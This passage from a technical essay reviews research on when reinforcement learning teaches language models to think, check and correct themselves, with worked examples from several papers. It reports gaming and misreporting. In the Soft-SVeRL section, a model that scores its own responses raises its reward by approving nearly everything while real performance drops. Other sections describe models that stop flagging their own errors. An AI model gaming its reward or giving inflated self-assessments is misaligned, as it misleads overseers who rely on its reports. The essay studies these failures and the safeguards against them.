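| State of the world | Changes | Stays the same |
| Thought state | Stays the same | Changes |
| Reward | Whatever the action earns | 0 |
| Time taken | One step | One step |

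The agent's choice depends on both the state of the world and its thought state, so different thoughts may lead it to behave differently in the same world state. Its behaviour in a fixed thought state is a sub-policy. A thought action switches the agent from one sub-policy to another.

Hanna and Corrado make three assumptions:

- *Thoughts have predictable effects.* A given thought action in a given situation always leads to the same thought state. This is true of language models, where writing a token simply adds it to the text.
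- *Rewards are never negative.* Otherwise an agent might think just to put off a penalty.
- *Some positive reward is always within reach.* Otherwise the agent could be in a hopeless state, where it makes no difference whether it thinks or acts.

They also assume that a thought takes as long as an action. If thoughts were *k* times faster, a discount of γ^(1/k) would suit thoughts better. They further assume that the world stays the same while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for writing or board games but not for driving.

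### Why a perfect agent would not think

Under these assumptions, no optimal policy ever takes a thought action. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that the best possible policy did think in some state of the world.
2. It cannot think forever, because that would earn nothing and some other policy would earn more.
3. So it acts after some number *k* of thoughts. Let *v* be the value of the situation it is in when it acts.
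4. The *k* thoughts delayed every reward by *k* steps, so the value at the outset was only γᵏ × v.
5. The thoughts changed nothing in the world. The agent could have taken the same actions without them and earned the same rewards *k* steps sooner, for a value of *v*.
6. Since *v* is positive and γ is less than 1, *v* is larger than γᵏ × v. The original policy was therefore not the best possible.

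The fifth step is the important one. A thought can help only by changing what the agent does next, and a perfect agent would do the right thing without it. For example, a chess player who knew the best move in every position would have no reason to stop and think.

### Why a learning agent might

Hanna and Corrado study learning through policy iteration, an idealised procedure that most model-free methods approximate. Each round works out the value of every state under the current policy. It then switches the policy, in every state, to whichever option looks best on the assumption that the agent will follow its *current* policy afterwards. The two kinds of option have these values:

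value of acting = reward now + γ × value of the next state of the world, in the same thought state

value of thinking = γ × value of the same state of the world, in the new thought state

Suppose the agent currently acts in some situation and a round of policy iteration replaces that action with a thought. The thought must have scored higher than every available action, including the current one. The current action's score is the value of the old thought state under the current policy, and the thought's score is γ times the value of the new one. The new thought state must therefore be more valuable under that policy, by more than 11 per cent at γ = 0.9 and by more than about 1 per cent at γ = 0.99. Even a gain that large doesn't guarantee that training will adopt the thought, because some other action may score higher still.

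Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten cells. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at the right end. In one of its two thought states it always walks left, and in the other it always walks right. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is five steps from the goal in the first thought state. If it keeps walking left, it earns nothing. If it changes its thought state and then walks right, the reward is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.590. If it walks right at once, the reward comes one step sooner and is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.656.

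Walking right at once is best, but policy iteration doesn't find this immediately. The values in that cell develop as follows, if the policy stays as it is whenever two options tie:

| Round | Value of stepping right | Value of thinking first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.590 | Think |
| 2 to 4 | 0.590 | 0.590 | Think |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.590 | Step right |

In round 1, a step to the right seems worthless because under the current policy the agent would just walk back. In rounds 2 to 4, the agent would stop to think in the next cell instead, so stepping right only postpones the thought. Meanwhile, the agent learns to act without thinking in the cells nearest the goal, one more cell each round. By round 5 these include the next cell, so thinking first becomes a waste of time. Hanna and Corrado's own run follows this pattern. After one round the agent thinks and then walks to the goal,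 after four rounds it thinks only when far from the goal, and after ten it doesn't think at all.

If both sub-policies had walked left at first, thinking would never have appeared. The agent would learn to step right from the cell next to the goal in round 1, from the cell before that in round 2, and so on. It would learn this equally in both thought states, so switching between them would never help. The agent would still eventually reach the goal, but by learning how to act.

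When an agent learns through training to use a thought, Hanna and Corrado interpret that thought as a step of policy improvement that the agent carries out on the spot. Training normally improves a policy by changing its weights, whereas a thought switches the agent to a better sub-policy for the current situation without changing them. If the agent learns to use two thoughts in a row, each leads to a better sub-policy than the one before. The agent should stop thinking when the benefit of another thought would be smaller than the loss from the delay. Game programs that search ahead also improve their choice for the current position, but they do so by simulating possible futures, which a thought need not involve.

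Self-correction fits this scheme. Training should favour rejecting a wrong draft if the language model's fresh attempts often succeed, because the rejection then leads to a better thought state, but not if the model would only repeat its mistake. The theory treats self-correction like any other useful thought, such as writing down a partial sum, so we can't use it to predict which kind an agent will learn. Each episode also begins from a given starting thought state, so in this theory an agent's thoughts can help with the current problem, but only the training procedure carries anything over to the next one.

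### How a learner finds the thought

Policy iteration compares all the options exactly, but a real learner has to find a reward before it can learn from it. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduces a measure of how hard this is. It describes a simple learner that tries every possible sequence of the next few actions. After each sequence, the learner lets a starting policy, often a random one, play on to the end several times. The effective horizon, *H*, combines how many actions ahead the learner has to search with how many of these playouts it needs. If a task lasts *T* steps and offers *A* actions at each, the learner needs about T² × A^H steps of experience. In the worst case, where only one sequence of actions earns any reward, the number of steps grows with A^T.

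For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, *H* is at most 10.2. By the worst-case formula, solving this task would take about 10²⁵ steps, but two standard algorithms solve it in under 1.5 million. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on 155 games and puzzles. On the 95 it solved, the estimates from *H* had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

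The starting policy matters because it plays out the rest of each attempt. For tasks where the only reward is for reaching a goal, Laidlaw and colleagues show that:

H ≤ 1 + log_A (log(2T) / p)

Here *p* is a lower bound on the chance that the starting policy reaches the goal after any given action. Doubling *p* halves the resulting bound on experience.

Hanna and Corrado apply this to an agent with two thought states. Let *p₀* be the bound on its chance of reaching the goal from the ordinary thought state, *p₁* the bound from the better one, and *p_c* the least chance that it takes the thought leading from one to the other. Thinking lowers the bound on the effective horizon if:

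p_c × p₁ > p₀

Suppose the ordinary sub-policy reaches the goal once in 1,000 attempts and the better one once in five. If the agent takes the right thought 5 per cent of the time, the product is 0.01, and the bound on experience falls to a tenth. If it takes the thought only 0.2 per cent of the time, the product is 0.0004, which is worse than not thinking because the agent uses the better sub-policy too rarely.

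This result doesn't prove that learning gets faster, because it only lowers an upper bound. But the condition is useful because it separates two things a starting policy needs: a sub-policy worth switching to and a reasonable chance of switching to it.

### Two tests

Hanna and Corrado classify a language model's tokens as environment actions if they affect how a grader scores the response, and as thought actions if the grader ignores them. Both kinds come from the same vocabulary, so the same word can be a thought in one place and part of the answer in another. In DeepSeek-R1, every token between the thinking tags is a thought action.

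Their addition test checks whether thoughts of this kind lead to a better position by adding ready-made partial sums to the prompt. For 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, the longer prompt went on to give the partial sums 8599, 13536 and 20018, which left the model to add 20018 and 6850. The partial sums raised the accuracy of all eleven models. The smallest gain, in Tulu-2-7b, was from 0.3 to 28.5 per cent.

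The prompts supplied correct partial sums, so the test shows that such thoughts help a model that has them, but not that the model would produce them. It compares *p₁* with *p₀* but does not measure *p_c*. By the same arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which went from 5.1 to 96.1 per cent, would need to write correct partial sums unprompted more than about 5.3 per cent of the time for thinking to help. That is probably easy for a model with this sort of training, but weaker models might write wrong partial sums, which can be worse than none. Hanna and Corrado did not then train any of these models, so their conclusion that the models are "primed" for thinking is a prediction.

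Hanna and Corrado did train agents in their second test, which uses a five-by-five grid. The agent can move in four directions or output the letter A, B or C, which has no effect on the grid. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate a wandering agent. At each step this agent had a 25 per cent chance of picking a new letter. It headed for the lower right corner after an A and the upper left corner after a B. The transformer reads the whole episode so far, including its own outputs, so it learned to head for the matching corner after writing an A or a B.

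Reinforcement learning then set a task that this imitation had not covered, which was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left. Success earned 1 and anything else earned 0. Four agents attempted it:

| Starting policy | Letters allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Yes | Learned fastest |
| Pre-trained | No | Began to learn, but took many more rounds |
| Untrained | Yes | Did not learn |
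| Untrained | No | Did not learn |

Being able to think did not help an agent that had nothing for its thoughts to activate. In the successful agent, thoughts made up about 30 per cent of actions at first and later levelled off at about 15 per cent, or roughly two thoughts in the best episodes, which last 14 steps. When Hanna and Corrado watched a trained agent, it wrote A, walked to the lower right, wrote B and walked to the upper left.

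The pre-trained agent without letters was not expected to learn, but it did. Two or three moves downwards in a row made the transformer likely to keep heading for the lower right corner. Its ordinary moves could therefore guide its later moves as a thought would, because it could read them back. The letters were just easier to discover, since one letter had the same effect as several moves.

The experiment shows that the mechanism can work under conditions that Hanna and Corrado arranged. They designed the pre-training so that the letters would be useful, and confirmed this before reinforcement learning began by forcing the agent to write A at the start and B at the first corner. But the agent still had to find the right order and timing. The trained agent changed its destination with a purpose, which the wandering agent had done only at random. "Selecting" existing behaviour can therefore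 include combining old pieces into a plan that nobody demonstrated.

The theory also predicts that thinking will eventually disappear, but the gridworld result only partly supports this. The share of thoughts fell by half, but the agent kept producing about the minimum number it needed to use the letters. More training might have eliminated these too, though the agent had little left to gain, since dropping both thoughts would have saved only two steps.

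Hanna and Corrado leave open where useful thought states might come from in domains other than language. They suggest that an agent needs varied pre-training and some way to change its own internal state. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) describes a related, independently developed design for classification. Its agent starts by giving every label the same probability and refines these probabilities over several steps. Each step updates both its internal state and its prediction, so it doesn't have to choose between thinking and acting.

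### How far the starting policy limits the agent

The theorem about adopting thoughts applies to a single round of improvement, in which training can adopt a thought only if it leads to something the current policy already does better. But the policy changes between rounds. A sub-policy that was no better than the others in round 1 may be much better by round 100, which makes a thought leading to it useful. For example, writing out partial sums does little for a model that adds badly, but it starts to help once training improves the model's addition of two numbers. So even if training only selects, an agent can end up with useful thinking that its starting policy did not contain.

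It is also hard to say what a starting policy "contains". *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every possible text of finite length some probability, however small. If any probability above zero counts, every model already contains every proof. "Contains" therefore has to mean that the model produces the right reasoning often enough for it to appear in a realistic number of attempts. By that standard, each of the eight trained models examined in the paper lost more solvable questions than it gained.

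Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how a poor starting policy affects the number of samples training needs. They define coverage as the largest ratio, over all answers, of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. If the best policy gives a particular proof half the time and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, the ratio is at least 500,000. This is roughly how many answers one would have to draw from the base model to find a good one by chance. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework must draw at least about that many samples, unless training heavily penalises departures from the base model.

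The amount of reward data need not grow in the same way. An algorithm that seeks out informative answers can learn from far fewer graded answers than the coverage ratio would lead one to expect, though it still needs the computing time to find them. An agent with a poor starting policy can therefore still reach good reasoning, but it may need a lot of computing time. The proofs cover a simplified kind of model, similar to a network in which training adjusts only the last layer, so they are a useful guide to full-scale training but don't guarantee the same results.

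Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, exploring an answer piece by piece can make the work needed depend on how likely each token is, instead of how likely the whole answer is. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the complete solution about once in a million attempts, but the next correct step in about half its attempts. A new line of reasoning made of familiar steps may therefore be much easier to reach than sampling whole answers would suggest. The gridworld agent, which already knew how to reach each corner, benefited from something similar.

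### When thinking stays useful

The claim that thinking eventually disappears depends on conditions that many real agents don't meet. One is that thinking lowers the agent's return. Researchers who train language models often set γ to 1, as *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) does. In the corridor, thinking first and walking straight to the goal would then both give a return of exactly 1, so training would put no pressure on the agent to stop thinking unless it risked running out of time. The other half of the theory still holds, because a thought must still lead to a better result than the current action before training reinforces it over that action.

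The proof also assumes that the agent has nothing left to find out. Work on metareasoning drops this assumption and reaches the opposite conclusion. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out the usual formal model, in which computations, much like thought actions, have no effect on the outside world and always carry a penalty. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) show in *Selecting Computations* that an optimal agent will still often compute, because it doesn't know how good its options are.

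In one example from Hay and colleagues, an agent chooses between two options. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers both rates equally likely. Without any simulation, the agent expects 0.5 from either option. If it simulates the uncertain option once and the simulation succeeds, it expects that option to succeed 5/9 of the time and chooses it. If the simulation fails, it chooses the other option. This raises its expected result to about 0.528, so one simulation is worth running if it subtracts less than 0.028 from that result. If each simulation subtracts 0.01, a general limit that Hay and colleagues prove implies that the best policy runs no more than about eight simulations on average.

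Hanna and Corrado's perfect agent has no such uncertainty. Its state contains everything relevant, and it has already learned the best action in every state. An agent that doesn't know what its options will lead to, or even which task it is facing, has a lasting reason to think.

The remaining condition is that the agent can store the best action for every situation. In the proof that a perfect agent never thinks, the agent does immediately what it would otherwise have done after thinking. In the corridor, this means copying "walk right" into the bad thought state, which takes very little storage because there are only ten cells. But there are 9,000 four-digit numbers, so adding five of them gives about 6 × 10¹⁹ possible questions, far more than a network with seven billion weights could memorise. To answer at once, the network would have to do the whole calculation in a single pass. If it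 can't, writing out partial sums remains the best it can do, however long training continues.

Limited room also favours thinking when many situations call for the same behaviour. Suppose that 100 situations each need the same routine of 20 actions. Storing the routine separately for each takes 2,000 entries. Storing it once, along with 100 thoughts that lead to it, takes 120. An agent with room for 500 entries can handle all 100 situations only if it thinks. Thinking adds one step of delay each time, but the agent has no faster policy available.

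Hanna and Corrado raise this possibility themselves. They cite the "big world hypothesis", that an agent will never have enough capacity to learn every possible task. It will keep meeting tasks it has never seen or has forgotten, and thinking might let it quickly apply its existing abilities to them. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* notes that when researchers limit an agent's capacity relative to its environment, the best solutions keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed policy. Hanna and Corrado add that such an agent would keep reinforcing the sub-policies it uses often and might forget those it rarely uses. It would then have fewer sub-policies that thinking could trigger when an unusual problem came up.

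## The view that self-analysis needs a reward of its own

An agent may be capable of a useful thought and still not learn to use it, because training also has to find out that the thought was useful. An outcome reward supplies one number for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. The case for a direct reward starts from there:

1. An agent learns to examine its reasoning well only if training strengthens the examinations that help and weakens those that don't.
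2. A single number at the end doesn't show whether any particular examination helped.
3. Training can therefore tell good examinations from bad ones only by comparing many attempts.
4. At first, good examinations are rare and improve results only modestly.
5. So an outcome reward teaches self-analysis slowly, badly or not at all, and rewarding the examination itself would work better.

Psychologists rely on similar reasoning when they give people feedback on how they plan, and not just on how the plan turns out. The last step of the argument is weak, because the mathematics of training supports the conclusion that an agent rewarded only for results would learn self-analysis slowly much better than the conclusion that it would not learn it at all.

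### One number for every token

The probability that a model writes a particular text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(text) = log π(token 1) + log π(token 2) + … + log π(last token)

Training tries to raise the average reward, which is the sum of P(text) × reward over all possible texts. Adjusting the weights changes P(text) but not the reward for a given text. The gradient of P(text), written ∇P(text), is the direction of adjustment that raises it fastest, and it equals P(text) × ∇log P(text). Therefore:

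gradient of average reward = average over sampled texts of [reward × (∇log π(token 1) + … + ∇log π(last token))]

Subtracting a baseline, such as the group's average reward, reduces the noise without changing the direction of the average update. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the advantage, *A*. Each token contributes *A* × ∇log π(token) to the update, with the same *A* for every token.

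*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO without discounting assigns credit between attempts but not within an attempt. Training can therefore reward a useless step and, as *TACO* (2026) explains for agents that call tools, penalise a correct one when a later step makes the answer wrong. Both errors can affect reflection. Training makes a model more likely to approve faulty lines if it approved one and still reached the right answer by luck, and less likely to catch mistakes if it caught a real one but then corrected it wrongly.

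Like the effects on idle remarks, these errors largely cancel over many attempts. In the average, what remains is the difference the token makes to the chance of success. The average update therefore points in the right direction, and the difficulty is the noise around it. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) separates the two by supposing that each token makes some hidden contribution to the advantage:

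push on a token = (its own contribution + the contributions of all other tokens) × ∇log π(token)

If an answer had 500 tokens whose contributions were independent and equally variable, the total would have 500 times the variance of a single contribution, so the noise would be about 22 times as large as the signal. Real tokens are not equally variable. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that the model is seriously uncertain at only a small fraction of tokens, which act as forks between different lines of reasoning. The start of a check is plausibly one of these forks, so its signal may stand out better than the average token's.

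### How many attempts it takes

In the earlier example, a check that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones raised accuracy from 60 to 69.6 per cent. Suppose some attempts contain such a check and the rest do not. How many attempts would it take for the difference in accuracy to exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance?

The success rate of *n* attempts with a check has a standard error of √(0.696 × 0.304 / *n*). At *n* = 93, this is about 4.8 percentage points, and twice that is just under the gain of 9.6 points. Attempts without a check are so common that their success rate adds almost no uncertainty. About 93 attempts with a check are therefore enough to detect the gain, but the model may have to make many more attempts to produce them. The table also covers the harder case, where second attempts at difficult questions succeed less often and the gain is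 halved.

| Share of attempts with a check | Attempts needed for a gain of 9.6 points | Attempts needed for a gain of 4.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 930,000 | 4,000,000 |

A training run that samples eight answers to each of 20,000 questions, and goes through the questions twice, produces 320,000 attempts. That is plenty to evaluate a habit that appears in one attempt in 100, but too few for one that appears in one in 10,000. As in the theory of thought actions, the starting policy matters because training can't evaluate what the agent hardly ever does.

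These figures are only a rough guide, because the optimiser doesn't run a significance test. It adjusts the weights a little at every step, and the evidence builds up faster if checks become more common. The figures may also overstate the difficulty for a network that already represents whether its answer is wrong. When the first answer is wrong, flagging it raises the chance of success from 0 to 60 per cent, and a difference that large can show up in a handful of attempts.

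If each verdict earned its own reward, it would take about 20 checks instead of 93 to tell the discriminating check from the useless one. The discriminating check gives the right verdict on 74 answers in 100, because it flags 20 wrong answers and keeps 54 right ones, while the useless check gives the right verdict on 54. But a direct reward doesn't make checks more frequent. If only one attempt in 10,000 contains a check, it still takes about 200,000 attempts to collect 20.

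Designers usually avoid that problem by telling the agent to reflect every time, as in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*. In this example, the instruction saves far more attempts than the reward does. A fair test of direct reward therefore has to give the same instruction to the agent without that reward.

Better credit assignment doesn't require a reward for self-analysis either. *DRACO* (2026) keeps GRPO's reward and group comparison but gives each step its own advantage instead of a shared one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* surveys other methods that concentrate the update on uncertain tokens or use a learned prediction of the final result. With such a prediction, if expected success jumps after the agent rejects a draft, the rejection deserves credit. These methods address the second step of the argument, and the agent can still be rewarded only for results.

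### The reply that one reward trains both abilities

The most direct reply comes from Zhao and colleagues in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*. They divide a model's behaviour into a sampling policy, which writes a candidate answer with its reasoning, and a decision policy, which then chooses whether to stop or try again. Both belong to the same network, and the division is only a tool for analysis. In a successful retry, the model writes a wrong answer, decides to try again, writes a right answer and decides to stop. The update for this attempt separates into two parts:

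update = A × (sum of ∇log π for the two answers) + A × (sum of ∇log π for the two decisions)

The same advantage multiplies both parts. Zhao and colleagues call this balanced gradient attribution and argue that it lets a single reward train both abilities.

They contrast it with a penalty that many training recipes use to discourage the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of difference. The recipes calculate it token by token, so an answer of 300 tokens contributes 300 terms while the decision to stop contributes one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty holds the sampling policy close to its starting point and leaves the decision policy fairly free to change. They argue that fine-tuning on worked examples resembles such a penalty with no reward to counteract it, which would explain why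 fine-tuned models can write "let me recheck" fluently without correcting much.

They tested the account on multiplication with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training used products of a four-digit and a five-digit number, and the reward depended only on whether the final product was exactly right. A second copy of the model learned by imitating examples that included errors, checks and corrections. The tests used other sizes, with 100 problems of each:

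| Digits | Before training | Imitation with reflection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5 | 5% | 94% | 92% |
| 3 × 6 | 1% | 49% | 90% |
| 3 × 7 | 4% | 4% | 72% |
| 3 × 9 | 1% | 0% | 34% |

Zhao and colleagues then estimated how each policy contributed. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt is right, *c* the chance that the model stops after a right answer, and *w* the chance that it tries again after a wrong one. If the model can retry as often as it likes, then:

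accuracy = s × c / (1 − s × (1 − c) − (1 − s) × w)

As the problems got harder, the reinforcement-trained model's accuracy on first attempts fell from about 80 per cent to below 20. But it still rejected between 40 and 60 per cent of its wrong answers and almost none of its right ones. With *s* at 0.2, *c* at 1 and *w* at 0.5, the formula gives an accuracy of 33 per cent, close to the result for the largest problems. The imitation-trained model almost stopped rejecting wrong answers on hard problems, so its accuracy fell to that of its first attempts.

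The gaps between the two trained models are much too large to be sampling error. They show that a model trained on results alone can correct itself on problems unlike those it practised. It's unclear how much of this skill the training created, because Zhao and colleagues don't give decision rates for the original model.

### What equal scaling proves

The theorem is weaker support than the experiment. Its central fact is that one number multiplies the whole update, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* presents as a failure of credit assignment. Using the same multiplier throughout avoids favouring writing answers over judging them, but it also fails to distinguish good judgements from bad ones.

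A worked example in the appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper shows the difference. The model has to calculate 7 × 8, answers 54, tries again, answers 56 and stops. The whole attempt has an advantage of +0.5, so training reinforces both the wrong answer and the right one. Because the model already preferred the right answer, reinforcing the wrong one has the larger effect, and the net update pushes the sampling policy away from correct answers.

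Averaging over every attempt the model could make reverses this. Differentiating the accuracy formula at the example's starting values gives these results:

| What training adjusts | Push from the one successful retry | Average push over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the right answer | −0.099 | +0.112 |
| Trying again after a wrong answer | +0.099 | +0.090 |
| Stopping after a right answer | +0.050 | +0.011 |

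The columns use different scales, so only the signs and the proportions within each column matter. On average, all three behaviours improve, though stopping after a right answer gets only about a tenth of the push the others get. An outcome reward can therefore train both abilities, because of the averaging rather than the equal multiplier. The argument for direct reward is about how many attempts the averaging takes, which the theorem doesn't cover.

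Equal scaling also can't explain why imitation does worse, because fine-tuning on an example scales every token's gradient equally too, by a factor of 1. The more important differences are probably that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, including its mistakes, and makes the failed ones less likely.

The account of the KL penalty has a similar problem. Deciding to try again leads to another long answer, so the penalty on everything that follows counts against the decision. In the multiplication example, the penalty cancels about 80 per cent of the push towards trying again, so the decision policy is hardly free. The experiments don't settle the matter, because the reinforcement learning run used a very small penalty and Zhao and colleagues did not vary it.

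### Rewarding revision

Some researchers concluded early on that rewarding correctness alone was not enough. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a problem, told it there might be an error, and asked it to rewrite the solution, without revealing whether the first answer was right. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right on 52.6 per cent of mathematics problems at the first attempt and 41.4 per cent at the second. It changed a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6 per cent of all problems and a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8 per cent.

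Fine-tuning helped mainly by making the model more cautious about changing its answers. Training on pairs of wrong and right solutions reduced the share of answers the model spoiled to 3.6 per cent, but raised the share it fixed to only 5.4 per cent. When Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both solutions were right, the model stopped changing its answers altogether. They also found that a model trained on a fixed set of first attempts got better at correcting those attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. This supports the explanation that reinforcement learning works better than imitation because the model learns from its own mistakes.

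Plain reinforcement learning for correctness failed too. The model learned to give its best answer on the first attempt and change little or nothing on the second. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

One possible reason is that the untrained model lost 11.2 points by revising, so it could recover all of them just by leaving its answers alone. Learning to revise well would have taken longer and gained less at first. The outcome reward correctly discouraged harmful revision, but it left the model few revisions to learn from.

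Kumar and colleagues developed SCoRe, a method with two stages. The first stage trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, which prevents the model from solving the problem on the first attempt and then copying its answer. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. On the mathematics problems, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before this training and raised it by about 4.4 points afterward. Most of this 15.6-point improvement therefore came from revision no longer lowering accuracy.

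SCoRe shows that outcome reward can fail even when self-correction is possible. It is weaker evidence that a direct reward is the only remedy, because its first stage also changes the training, besides the direct reward. The finding also comes from older models in a fixed two-attempt format. Zeng and colleagues later found that checking increased in several base models rewarded only for correctness, when the models could decide where to check within a single answer.

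### Rewarding an honest verdict

Zhu's *Closing the Reflection Gap* provides a cleaner comparison, since both of its agents had to reflect but only one earned a reward for it. Zhu trained language models to write database queries. After each query, the agent saw what the database returned and gave a verdict of 1 if it believed it had completed the task and 0 if not. For the first two thirds of training, the new method, RefGRPO, adds 0.1 to the reward when the last verdict matches the true outcome.

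A bonus this small can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. Suppose all four runs in a group give wrong answers and only one admits it. Without the bonus, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With it, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the honest run gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a run with the only right answer in a group of four would get.

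In tasks with several turns, the bonus raised the accuracy of a model with seven billion parameters from 75.1 to 76.5 per cent. The share of correct answers among those the model flagged as wrong fell from 44.4 to 7.7 per cent. For a model with three billion parameters, accuracy rose only from 72.5 to 72.9 per cent, while that share fell from 36.5 to 2.2 per cent.

Zhu attributes the poor verdicts under plain outcome reward to a mismatch in credit assignment. When the agent is wrong and honestly flags the error, the attempt gets a negative advantage, which trains the agent to stop flagging errors. This is true of a single attempt but not of the average, because the last verdict comes after the last query and can't affect the result. Suppose the agent flags a particular wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. Training pushes against flagging in those attempts and against *not* flagging in the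 other 80 per cent. Each push is stronger in the less common case, so on average they cancel exactly (0.2 × 0.8 against 0.8 × 0.2). Apart from side effects of the training software, the outcome reward doesn't train the agent either to flag its errors or to stop flagging them.

Part of the apparent decline in the smaller model's verdicts may also be due to its improved accuracy. During plain reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 57.2 to 72.5 per cent, and the share of answers flagged as wrong that were actually right rose from 18.7 to 36.5 per cent. With the discriminating check from the earlier example, the same rise in accuracy raises that share from 21 to 35 per cent, even though the check has not changed, because there are fewer wrong answers to flag.

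Even with the bonus, the agent missed most of its errors. In single-turn tests, the smaller model flagged 26.3 per cent of its wrong answers after plain outcome training and about 30 per cent with a constant bonus. The bonus mainly reduced false alarms, so that almost every flag was correct. In the multi-turn tests, a larger constant bonus of 0.2 improved the verdicts further but reduced accuracy by a point, so improving one can worsen the other.

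Zhu then took partly trained versions of the smaller model and continued their training with each agent's own verdict as the reward, without any information about true outcomes. The agent that had earned the bonus improved by 2.8 points, from 67.1 to 69.9 per cent, while the agent trained on outcomes alone improved by 0.5 points, from 68.3 to 68.8. The outcome-only agent soon approved nearly all of its answers, so its rewards were almost identical and no longer separated good attempts from bad ones. The agent that had earned the bonus approved about 83 per cent, which was still too many, but its rewards varied enough for training to be useful.

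With the bonus, the same model reached 70.2 per cent when trained on true outcomes throughout, so its own verdicts were almost as useful as the true outcomes over this short stretch. The agent could see what its queries returned, so its verdicts did not rest on introspection alone.

### Rewarding the quality of reflection

A bonus for the right verdict doesn't reward good reasons. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to reward these too. They first fine-tuned models on the models' own critiques of their solutions, keeping only critiques that reached the right answer. During reinforcement learning, a stronger language model then scored the reflection in each attempt from 0 to 10 for judging truthfully, identifying specific errors, offering workable corrections, doing real verification and finding new ways forward. A reflection that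 misjudged whether a step was right could score at most 2.

A small reasoning model trained on the outcome reward alone levelled off at about 42 to 44 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It did the same when trained on the reflection score alone, but peaked near 49 per cent when trained on both. This suggests that the two signals carry different information. But the test has only 30 problems, so five points amount to one and a half problems, and the peak of a fluctuating curve overstates the method's performance. In the main results, the same model scored 44.2 per cent after the full procedure, barely above the range for either reward alone.

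Wang and colleagues also asked a model with seven billion parameters to critique answers by another model, which had solved 23.3 per cent of the problems. Before training, the seven-billion-parameter model's critiques lowered that share to 20 per cent. After training, its critiques raised the share from 23.3 to 50 per cent, correcting nine answers and making one correct answer wrong. Yet the trained model solved 63.1 per cent of these problems on its own, so it could have produced many of the corrections by ignoring the first answer and starting again.

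The judge also complicates the comparison. It was a strong model that could point out mistakes the smaller one had missed, so its scores added knowledge as well as helping with credit assignment. An improvement under such a reward doesn't show that training on outcomes alone had left information in those outcomes unused.

### When the agent supplies its own reward

A designer without an answer key or a stronger judge might let the agent reward itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit and a list of forbidden words. The model wrote a response, then judged whether it met each requirement on a checklist. Its reward was the share of requirements it judged met.

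The reward rose while performance fell. On IFEval, a test that checks such requirements by fixed rules, the score dropped from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent within 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, because the judge comes to approve almost everything. Since the same weights write and judge, training can raise the reward in two ways:

change in reward = gain from writing responses the judge prefers + gain from judging the same responses more generously

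The second term is zero if the judge is separate and fixed, but not if the same model writes and judges the responses. The model can then increase its reward by approving everything, which is much easier than writing better responses. It also tends to be overconfident about the sort of response it writes most readily, so its judgement is least reliable on the responses it judges most often in training.

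Using the original model as a separate, unchanging judge avoided the collapse but brought no benefit, as the score was 73.8 per cent. Dash and colleagues had more success with a shared network when they added safeguards. They trained the judge on examples with known labels and on recent responses that it had judged with confidence, took several votes on each requirement, and penalised approvals in responses that failed overall. After 100 steps, the best version scored 77.0 per cent. Larger external judges brought the score to between 84 and 85 per cent in longer runs, and exact rules brought it to 88.9 per cent.

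A reward for self-analysis therefore has to reward *accurate* self-analysis, which requires a way to check accuracy. RefGRPO uses the known outcome, Wang and colleagues use a stronger model, and Dash and colleagues use a set of labelled examples. Without such a check, the reward can damage the ability it was meant to develop.

### Necessary, or only faster?

In principle, an agent doesn't need a direct reward for examining its own thinking if that examination can change a result it is rewarded for. On average, training updates favour checks that help, and in the multiplication experiment, a model used such checks after training on results alone. A direct reward can still make learning faster and more reliable, because it can reduce the number of attempts needed and give a signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

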